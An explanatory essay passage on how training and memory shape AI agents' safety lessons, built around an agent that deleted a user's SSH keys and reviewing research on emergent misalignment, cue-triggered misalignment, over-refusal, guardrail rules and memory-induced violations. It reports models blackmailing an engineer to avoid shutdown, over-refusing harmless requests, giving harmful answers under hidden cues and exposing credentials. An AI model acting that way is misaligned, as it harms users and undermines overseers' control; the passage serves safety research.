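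Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token $y_t$ of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce that response. For Dana's incident, $x$ could be the session up to the moment the agent found `.ssh`, and $y$ could be a corrected next step in which the agent lists the folder's contents and asks Dana about them.

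The formula doesn't specify how broadly the model should apply the lesson. The loss would fall if the model became more careful about SSH keys, about hidden folders, or about deleting anything. The developer can find out which of these happened only by watching what the model does.

Fine-tuning is the closer match to neocortical learning, and it carries the risk of catastrophic interference. It also leaves no record of where a lesson came from. If a fine-tuned agent starts refusing to delete old build output, the developer has no written rule to read and no link to the training example that caused the refusal. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but that also discards everything the model has learned since.

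### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a lesson trained into a model's weights can affect far more of its behavior than anyone intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model trained on those requests answered the same questions normally. So the effect seemed to depend on the apparent intent behind the flawed code as well as the code itself.

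*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. The paper also cites work by Turner and colleagues in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while almost always staying coherent.

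The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out items from the field each model had trained on. They scored each behavior by how much of the remaining room for getting worse the model had used up:

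$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

A behavior that rose from 60% of answers to 80% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero. Some of Ministral's bad answers may have been plain mistakes, since it also lost almost seven points on tests of ability. The training method may have left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, which could explain its low score.

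The same experiment shows that a developer could easily miss the damage. On the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on average, even though their answers had become more discriminatory.

Incidents are examples of an agent doing harm, so a developer should not train a model to imitate them, but this could happen by accident. If the agent reported success to Dana, software that selects successful runs for training would include that session. The experiments used deliberately bad answers, so they don't establish that honest mistakes spread in the same way. The results still aren't reassuring, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' tests.

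### Why it might spread

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

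Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features like these in four open models to a sample of one million web documents. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is about as close as anyone has come to tracing a trait in the weights to its source, but it identifies a genre of text, whereas a written rule could be traced to the events of a particular day.

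Other researchers doubt that the effect needs a special explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes the persona account for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and questions whether the spread is surprising given which texts the model already represented as similar. In line with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against each other. On either account, the spread depends on associations the model already had, so a developer can't tell how far a lesson will spread just by reading the examples.

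### Cures that leave something behind

Fine-tuning on a few safe examples can appear to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and it became possible to misalign the recovered model again.

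Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more worrying kind of incomplete fix. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked it questions with and without a cue from the bad examples. In one mixture, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe.

| Bad examples in the mixture | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
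|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mentioned fishing, seafood or the sea |
| 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer had to be a Python string |

Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect of the cue either. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

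Developers have also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. The trained model then shows the behavior much less often when no such instruction is given. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling the model it is evil brings the behavior back, and that even the instruction "You write secure code" does so to some degree.

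In all these cases, the model has learned to apply a behavior under conditions that nobody specified. A Python string is irrelevant to whether an answer should be harmful, just as Friday is irrelevant to whether Dana's keys were safe to delete. The same could happen to a good lesson. If every corrected example begins with a user who is short of disk space, the agent might learn to look inside folders only when someone mentions disk space.

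### Learning to refuse too much

Training a model on corrected behavior avoids teaching it to imitate the harm, but often makes it refuse harmless requests. Two benchmarks from 2024, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure this over-refusal with safe questions that contain alarming words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a conventional set of refusals, and the model then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

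*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most reasoning models still refuse noticeably too much after safety training, and that its own improved method does too in some settings. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since a model could achieve it by answering everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, therefore adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

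For agents, a refusal learned in conversation can also be too narrow. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares how five models handled unsafe requests in chat and when they could use tools. Models that refused a request in chat sometimes carried it out with a tool. This happened with as many as 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat.

*Before Retrieval Begins* shows that the same training method can produce both kinds of error. This 2026 experiment trained models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data, then tested how they used tools. Three models made fewer harmful tool calls and still made 95% to 99% of their harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making calls on harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might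 give different results. Still, a developer who trained an agent on written apologies for deleting keys would have little idea whether it would delete fewer keys or fewer files of any kind.

### Details the training didn't need

A fine-tuned model may also fail to use facts that were in its training examples. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, named this problem after experiments with rats that began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they had learned something that was useless to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail to do this. A model's success depends on whether the fact is in its prompt or only in its training:

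| Question | "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt | The model only trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

To test this, the researchers trained models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data stated 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in reverse as well. Despite these many examples of reversal, the models scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

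A second test used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, the training data gave the full list of translations but never used certain symbols in a message. The model could recite the list, and it could encode those symbols correctly with the list in its prompt, but it almost always failed to encode them without it.

Putting the right training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, largely solved both problems. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did training on more text at once. The models also needed practice at using information within a single document. Without it, they scored about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even with the right document in the prompt. In a maze with 20 objects, the agent had practiced finding 15 and had only passed the other five. Retrieval helped it find those five, but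 it still did much worse on them than on the 15 it had practiced.

These models were small, and the researchers always supplied the relevant document, which a real agent would have to find. Large language models sometimes do combine facts from separate training documents, particularly when familiar associations point to the answer. But the result still fits Dana's case. After training on the incident, an agent might be able to say which folders the backup skips, yet wipe Dana's laptop to restore it from that backup without recalling the skipped folders. It would be much more likely to recall them with the transcript in its prompt, so training on an incident isn't a reason to delete the record.

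### Examples, rules and reasons

A developer who trains a model on an incident has to decide what the training text should contain. It could show the agent doing the right thing, state a rule, or explain why the rule makes sense.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, mostly favors cultivated judgment over clear rules. One reason it gives is that training on a narrow rule can teach a model something broader about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is an assistant that puts protecting itself first. Anthropic also says that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values.

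Emergent misalignment gives this argument some support, since narrow training changed a model's general character. But that training used harmful answers, and control training on good answers caused no such change. It is therefore only indirect evidence that training on a well-meant but rigid rule does similar damage.

Anthropic tested the value of reasons more directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), using fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant's responses in the training data also discussed its values and its reasons for acting, the rate fell to about 3%.

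Another dataset showed the assistant advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. It looked less like the test, but it worked as well as a set of imitation scenarios 28 times its size, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

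That is good evidence for richer training examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons. The responses with reasons came from a model with extra instructions about its principles, so they may have been better in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the responses the same and delete only the reasons. The scenarios also involved deliberate wrongdoing, whereas Dana's agent meant well and misunderstood a folder.

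Kim and Kim came closer to the cleaner test by editing 256 refusals of harmful requests to contain a refusal, a reason or both, changing as little else as possible. They then fine-tuned models on each version and counted how often the models answered the safe but alarming questions in XSTest.

| What the training responses contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a reason | 39% | 49% |
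| A refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| A reason only | 71% | 75% |
| A reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 83% |

Training on reasons greatly reduced over-refusal, but only when the reasons replaced the stock refusal. Adding a reason to a refusal made over-refusal worse. Kim and Kim think models learn to connect "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up". On two sets of harmful requests, though, models trained on specific reasons alone complied 4% to 8% of the time, compared with at most 2% for models trained on refusals with reasons. For a lesson about keys, these results favor "this folder may hold the only copy of a login key" over "I'm sorry, I can't delete that".

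Training on written principles works less well when later training examples contradict them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on many documents about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking an agent whether it checks folders before deleting them is therefore a poor way to find out.

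The documents also helped only somewhat with rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and the models learned those five with or without training on the documents. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 27B's rate from 26% to 37%.

Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents. Papers about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training. The two sets of results are compatible if descriptions help mainly when the examples agree with them or don't address the question. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. For an agent like Dana's, the contradictory examples would be ordinary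 clean-ups in which it deleted a folder without looking and nothing went wrong. These could easily make up far more than 2%, and a developer would have to correct or exclude them.

Clear rules are still useful because people can predict what an agent that follows them will do and check whether it did. Anthropic acknowledges these advantages and keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious cases. OpenAI relies on rules more heavily. An OpenAI researcher, writing personally in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, describes the company's Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, an earlier Anthropic experiment, found that training large models on the single principle of doing what's best for humanity could make them fairly harmless, but that detailed principles still gave finer control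 over particular harms.

Even a document written mainly in terms of values needs rules when someone wants to test whether a model follows it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules to measure how well models followed it, and found that newer models violated the rules much less often than older ones. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent to care about users' data can't observe care in a log, but can check for specific actions, such as whether the agent listed a folder's contents before deleting it. That is a good reason to keep the written rule about Dana's keys even if the training seems to have worked.

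## Deciding when a rule may act and testing whether it still holds

A well-written rule can still do harm if software applies it on too little evidence or in the wrong place. Before an agent deletes a folder, the software has to choose which stored rules to retrieve and how much to rely on them. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making this decision. The system improves a guardrail, a separate model that examines what an agent is about to do and answers "allow" or "refuse". It keeps the guardrail's weights fixed and changes only the rules the guardrail reads, which it builds from mistakes that users report.

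The system runs in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the guardrail judges each request, and users report its mistakes. A report contains the case and the correct answer.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending one of the two answers. One rule from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules.
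3. Software groups broad rules that have similar meanings, adds up their evidence and keeps the wording of one of them. No model rewrites an existing rule, so the wording can't drift as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.
4. Software also groups similar cases. If a group contains both answers, a fixed template produces a narrow local rule for each answer, listing the details that differ. In one group, someone wanted to mention that a friend had attended a lecture. This was usually fine if the lecture was public, but not if a fringe group with radical beliefs had held it.
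5. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves up to two broad rules and two local rules that resemble it. A broad rule must also pass a confidence gate. The guardrail reads the rules that remain, judges whether each one applies, and gives its answer. If no rules remain, it answers without them.

Steps 4 and 5 suit Dana's case quite well. A group containing `.ssh` and `.oldeditor` would have one refusal and one approval. If the reports mention what was in the folders, the template could list "held keys" and "held only cached files" as the difference. But LiSA receives only reports of mistakes. If the guardrail correctly let the agent delete `.oldeditor`, nobody would report it, and the group would lack the harmless case needed for comparison.

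### Where a narrow rule helps most

A broad rule gives the same answer for a whole group of requests, so it is wrong about the minority that need the other answer. Let $Z$ be the group a request falls into, and let $\eta$ be the share of requests in group $z$ that the guardrail should refuse. Narrower rules can remove at most this share of errors:

$$\Pr(Z=z)\cdot\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)$$

Suppose that 20% of an agent's deletions involve hidden folders, and the guardrail should refuse 30% of those. The error mass is $0.2\times0.3=0.06$, or 60 mistakes per 1,000 deletions. If another 50% involve temporary files, and the guardrail should refuse only 0.2% of those deletions, that adds one mistake per 1,000. Hidden folders therefore look like the better place for narrow rules.

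This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a harmful deletion has loss $H$ and a needless refusal has loss $C$, the second factor becomes $\min(\eta H,\,(1-\eta)C)$. With $H=1{,}000$ and $C=1$, refusing is the best single answer in both groups. The expected loss per deletion is then 0.14 for hidden folders and about 0.5 for temporary files, so the order reverses. When harm is severe, narrow rules are useful mainly because they let an agent do harmless work in a group it would otherwise have to avoid.

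Kim and colleagues use the formula as motivation. The software writes local rules for any group that has at least one case of each answer, and these rules don't have to pass the confidence gate. A single mistaken report can therefore create a false exception.

### How much evidence a broad rule needs

The gate estimates $\theta$, the probability that a broad rule gives the right answer the next time it comes up. LiSA starts by treating every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ supporting cases and $c$ contradicting ones, the estimate follows a Beta distribution:

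$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$$

The rule's confidence score is a low quantile of this distribution. At the 10% quantile, for example, there is a 90% probability that $\theta$ is higher than the score. With no contradictions, the $q$-quantile is $q^{1/(1+s)}$.

| Supporting cases, none contradicting | Share of cases that agree | Confidence at the 10% quantile | Confidence at LiSA's 5% quantile |
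|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

A simple success rate is a poor gate because it gives a rule with one supporting case the same score as a rule with 20, as the second column shows. LiSA requires the 5% quantile of a rule's confidence to be at least 0.55. Without contradictions, a rule with four supporting cases just misses and one with five passes. A single contradiction raises the requirement to seven.

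These scores are reliable only if each supporting case tests the rule separately, and LiSA's counting doesn't ensure this. A new rule starts with one supporting case for every report from that day with the same correct answer, even if the report is unrelated to the rule. If Dana reported the lost keys on the same day that four other people reported unrelated wrong approvals, a rule about key folders could start with five supporting cases and pass immediately.

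Another problem is that a successful refusal leaves little evidence. If users report only mistakes, a needless refusal can produce a complaint, but nobody reports a deletion that a rule correctly prevented. A rule with five supporting cases and one complaint has a confidence of 0.48, which is too low to pass. Useful rules could disappear from the guardrail's prompt this way, so developers need to test rules deliberately as well as count reports.

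### The severe hazard seen once

If LiSA counted only relevant cases, a rule from Dana's incident would have a confidence of 0.22, and four more people would have to lose their keys before the guardrail could read it. Recall-gated consolidation has the same drawback because it requires an event to recur.

LiSA lets developers set separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse. If the guardrail would do the opposite without the rule, the cost comparison for an animal avoiding a dangerous place also gives the thresholds here:

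$$\tau_{\text{refuse}}=\frac{C}{C+H},\qquad \tau_{\text{allow}}=\frac{H}{C+H}.$$

If a harmful deletion is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the thresholds for refusing and allowing deletions are 0.09 and 0.91. At the 10% quantile, a rule that allows deletions would need 24 supporting cases with no contradictions, while a rule that refuses them would need only one.

In fact, it would need none, because LiSA's starting assumption already gives an untested rule a confidence of 0.10. A low threshold for refusals would accept "never delete files" as readily as a careful rule about keys. Using a low quantile is also cautious only for rules that allow actions, because it delays the protection provided by rules that refuse them.

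So developers have to limit the scope of a rule from a single severe incident and what it can make the agent do. The rule about Dana's keys only makes the agent look and perhaps ask, so if it is wrong, Dana answers an unnecessary question, which is much less harmful than a failed task. A developer could let such a rule take effect immediately but require more evidence before letting it block a command outright or cover more kinds of deletion.

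Kim and colleagues did not establish how well separate thresholds work. Changing the thresholds in their experiments revealed little because the surviving rules often reached high confidence.

### LiSA in simulated use

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests to agents. They simulated 10 days of use with 50 requests a day for privacy, and five days with 60 a day for the harmful requests. After each day they tested the guardrail on separate cases. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". They are for the guardrail model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the last day, averaged over the three sets. For two of the columns, the researchers reversed a random share of the reported answers.

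| What the guardrail could use | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules did better than retrieved cases when the reports were correct, but lost this advantage when 20% of the reports were wrong. A wrong report can affect many different requests if it is turned into a general rule, but only similar requests if it is stored as a case. LiSA kept most of its improvement at that error rate.

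The local rules and the gate seem to serve different purposes. With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959, though results then varied more between runs. With 20% of the answers reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the gate, slightly below the score for retrieved cases, and 0.883 with a gate that used the simple success rate. The score also depends heavily on the quality of the model that writes the rules. When Flash-Lite wrote them instead of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score fell to 0.915, a bigger loss than from removing the local rules.

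Real use would probably be harder than the simulation, which reported every mistake the guardrail made. People notice a needless refusal at once but may not notice a harmful approval for months, so their reports would tend to favor rules that allow things. The simulation also reversed answers independently at random, while real users can share a misconception. Five people who all think old hidden folders are junk would submit five matching reports. Macro-F1 combines harmful approvals and needless refusals, so the scores don't show which kind of error LiSA prevented.

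### Four kinds of test case

A developer can test a new rule on throwaway accounts and worthless files without waiting for reports. The test needs four kinds of case, because an agent can pass any three and still fail the fourth.

| Kind of case | Example for Dana's rule | Correct behavior | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original incident | The Friday clean-up, with worthless keys in `.ssh` | Leave the folder alone or ask | The rule is missing, too vague, or never reached the agent |
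| The same hazard in another form | Deleting `.gnupg`, which holds the only copy of the encryption keys | Look inside, then ask | The rule is overspecific |
| A harmless neighbor | Deleting `.oldeditor`, which holds only cached files | Look inside, then delete it without asking | The rule is overgeneralized |
| A case governed by an older rule | Deleting `.venv`, which Dana has allowed, or running a command with a badly set path variable | Delete `.venv` without asking, and check the path before running the command | The new rule has erased or overridden an older one |

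The rule "never delete `.ssh`" passes every row except the second. "Never delete files" passes the first two but fails on `.oldeditor` and `.venv`. An agent with either rule would look safe to a developer who reran only the original incident.

The last row needs both permissions and prohibitions. A new warning about hidden folders might stop the agent from deleting `.venv`, and might also displace an older warning about paths from the few rules that the software retrieves. The second failure is easier to overlook because the agent keeps working and doesn't ask anyone an unnecessary question.

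The developer should also run every case without the new rule. If the agent checks `.gnupg` even without the rule, passing that test isn't evidence that the rule works. When the agent fails with the rule in memory, the developer can paste the rule into the prompt and try again. If the agent then passes, the problem is retrieval. If it still fails, the wording is probably at fault, or the model doesn't follow the rule.

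SHE and AutoSpec also check proposed changes on labeled cases before keeping them. The model that writes Dana's rule can see the original incident and the deletion of `.oldeditor`, but some variations in each row should stay hidden from it. Otherwise it could just list the test folders as exceptions.

One run per case isn't enough, given IBM's warning about differences between runs. An agent that still deletes the keys in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row. The developer needs 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 if the agent fails once in 100 runs. Simulated deletions are easy to run, so the developer can do this for a handful of severe hazards, but not for every coding tip in the memory.

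### Weighing misses against over-refusal

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases makes over-refusal look cheaper than it is, because most real actions are harmless. Let $\pi$ be the share of real decisions that involve the hazard. Suppose that a rule lowers the rate of misses by $\Delta m$ and raises the rate of over-refusal by $\Delta r$. The rule is worth having if

$$\pi\,\Delta m\,H>(1-\pi)\,\Delta r\,C.$$

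Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is hazardous, and a rule cuts misses from 50% to 5% while raising over-refusal from 1% to 4%. On a balanced test set, this looks like a large improvement. In real use, the rule does more good than harm only if a harmful deletion is more than about 67 times as bad as a needless refusal.

That depends on what the rule makes the agent do, so the same test results can justify a rule that asks a question without justifying one that blocks an action. If Dana loses one minute to an extra question, the harm has to exceed a little over an hour, and a weekend without access to the company's servers easily does. If the rule blocks a clean-up that Dana then has to spend half an hour doing by hand, the harm has to exceed about 33 hours.

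For irreversible harm, a developer might first set a maximum rate of misses and then look for the rule with the least over-refusal within that limit. This avoids having to estimate exactly how bad a disaster would be. But a high rate of over-refusal can also reduce safety, since people who face constant requests for approval may start granting them without reading.

The developer needs to rerun the four kinds of case whenever the model changes, someone edits the memory, or a fact behind the rule changes, as it would if Dana extended the backup to hidden folders. If a newer model passes every case without the rule, the developer could retire the rule but keep the tests.

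### Old rules in a growing memory

A rule can also stop working while its text stays the same, because the rest of the memory grows around it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, looked for this effect in ordinary use, with no attacker. Counting unsafe responses over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. When the researchers ran an agent through one Enron employee's mailbox, unsafe responses accumulated both with and without memory, while the company was nearing collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive.

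They therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the memory. They ran an office assistant through a stream of messages and saved a copy of its memory every 200 interactions. They then asked the assistant the same 40 questions with each copy, without adding the answers to it, and with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something in memory. The tests covered eight memory designs and used real Enron mailboxes as well as invented messages from a medical practice and a university office.

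Memory-induced violations generally became more common as the memory grew. In the invented offices, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

Summaries caused some of the violations. In one example, the memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

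These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, since the researchers chose many of the questions because they had caused trouble in a pilot. A random set of questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only the harm that memory does, not the unsafe responses that a stored warning might prevent, so the rates don't show whether a growing memory of safety rules does more good than harm.

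The second part of the study is closer to Dana's situation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents 20 tasks in which following a note from their own memory would expose passwords or other credentials. They then padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer conversations. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and software. For GPT-5.4 it reached 10% (two tasks) on one platform and 30% (six tasks) on another. No agent ever pointed out the problem. The researchers suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem routine, but they did not test these explanations separately.

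A developer should therefore run the four kinds of case with the agent's full memory loaded. Checking the retrieved notes before the agent responds may also help. The researchers' monitor caught 97% to 98% of memory-induced violations in the two invented offices, but judging by its scores, roughly half or more of its alarms were false.

### Success stories and approving users

Some stored notes push an agent toward harm. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 108 questions about subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and on 83 tasks involving tools. Each case came with a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. Each case ran for three rounds, and the software added the model's response to the memory after each round.

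On the questions, the models gave unsafe answers an average of 76% of the time in the first round and 75% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. The misleading memories clearly mattered here, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of the first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. On the tool tasks, however, the two models also tested without memory failed about as often either way, so those high failure rates aren't evidence that memory does harm.

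Xie and colleagues also read the unsafe answers and described several patterns, but did not measure how common each was. Models sometimes relied on a vivid anecdote, such as a story about coffee curing a migraine, over general guidance. They also treated violations, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour, as normal when the memory presented them that way. When a memory contained only the successes of a risky practice, they underestimated the risk.

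An agent's record of past clean-ups could easily contain notes like "Deleted an old hidden folder, freed two gigabytes, and the user was pleased", which combines an anecdote, a success and an approval. If the software retrieves three such notes alongside one warning about keys, the agent may follow the notes because they outnumber the warning. Developers should include such notes in the test for the original incident, and each note should state what the agent checked before it deleted anything.

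Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe answers in the first round from 76% to 56%. Letting models correct their memory and search the web reduced them to 38%, but the researchers did not separate the effects of the two tools on these questions. In later rounds, the models became worse at spotting misleading entries. A model that can correct its memory can also wrongly change a true warning, so a person should approve any change to a safety rule.

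### Errors that outlive a rule

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a mistaken rule shapes an agent's actions, the software records those actions, and a model later extracts the same mistake from the record as a new lesson. Suppose an agent's memory contains the rule "hidden folders unchanged for a year are leftovers", and the agent deletes ten such folders without trouble. If someone then removes the rule, the records of those ten deletions remain, and a model reviewing them could write the rule again.

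The researchers measured task success, not safety. Agents using three models did household chores, online shopping and science experiments, with 50 training tasks in each of ten rounds, followed by separate test tasks. Agents succeeded 49.0% of the time when they stored only written lessons, 53.5% when they stored raw runs, and 49.3% when they stored both. The best design kept the raw runs, wrote temporary guidance from them when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance after the task. It succeeded 59.9% of the time, which adds to the case for keeping raw runs.

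That design also learned from experience which kind of guidance to write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of discarding the guidance. Another test changed only whether the agent kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding it improved success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

The evidence for the cycle is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be suspect if they came from runs that had used a suspect lesson. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because they lead to both failures and bad lessons. In a small test with 30 tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time with no instructions, 20% with deliberately wrong ones, and 40% with correct ones. Compared with having no instructions,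 that is about one fewer task completed with wrong instructions and about five more with correct ones.

Discarding every rule after use would be risky for severe hazards, because the agent would have to retrieve the right incident and extract the right lesson before each dangerous action. A better use of the finding is to record which rules were in the prompt during each run. If a developer later withdraws a rule, the software can mark the runs that the rule influenced, so that a model doesn't treat them as independent evidence for the same idea.

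### Lessons with narrow conditions

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that learns safety lessons while tasks keep arriving. The system ran through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, 404 testing general safety and 620 involving an attack. After each task, a model read the transcript and the benchmark's verdict and could change the agent's prompt, lessons, procedures, notes on permissions, or instructions for using a guard model. The researchers also retrained the guard after the first 512 tasks.

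The model that writes the lessons has instructions to prefer "a narrowly conditioned lesson", which states when an action should go ahead and when it should stop. It may write a lesson after a single task, but it may add a new procedure only after at least three tasks show the same pattern. In one task, a user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent noted that it didn't know which grid that was, but sent a repair crew and restored power to one anyway. The resulting lesson omits the northern sector and keeps the relevant condition, an ambiguity that the agent has noticed but not resolved. In that situation, it tells the agent to investigate further, ask, or offer a plan instead of changing critical infrastructure.

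Over the whole stream, 14.0% of SafeCoEvo's tasks ended unsafely, compared with 24.1% for a version of SHE adapted to learn in the same way. SafeCoEvo also completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 64% for SHE. Without the retrained guard, 18.0% of SafeCoEvo's tasks ended unsafely, so most of its safety advantage came from the written guidance. Cheng and colleagues did not test the instruction about narrow conditions separately. The learning also depended on a verdict after every task, which few real users would supply.

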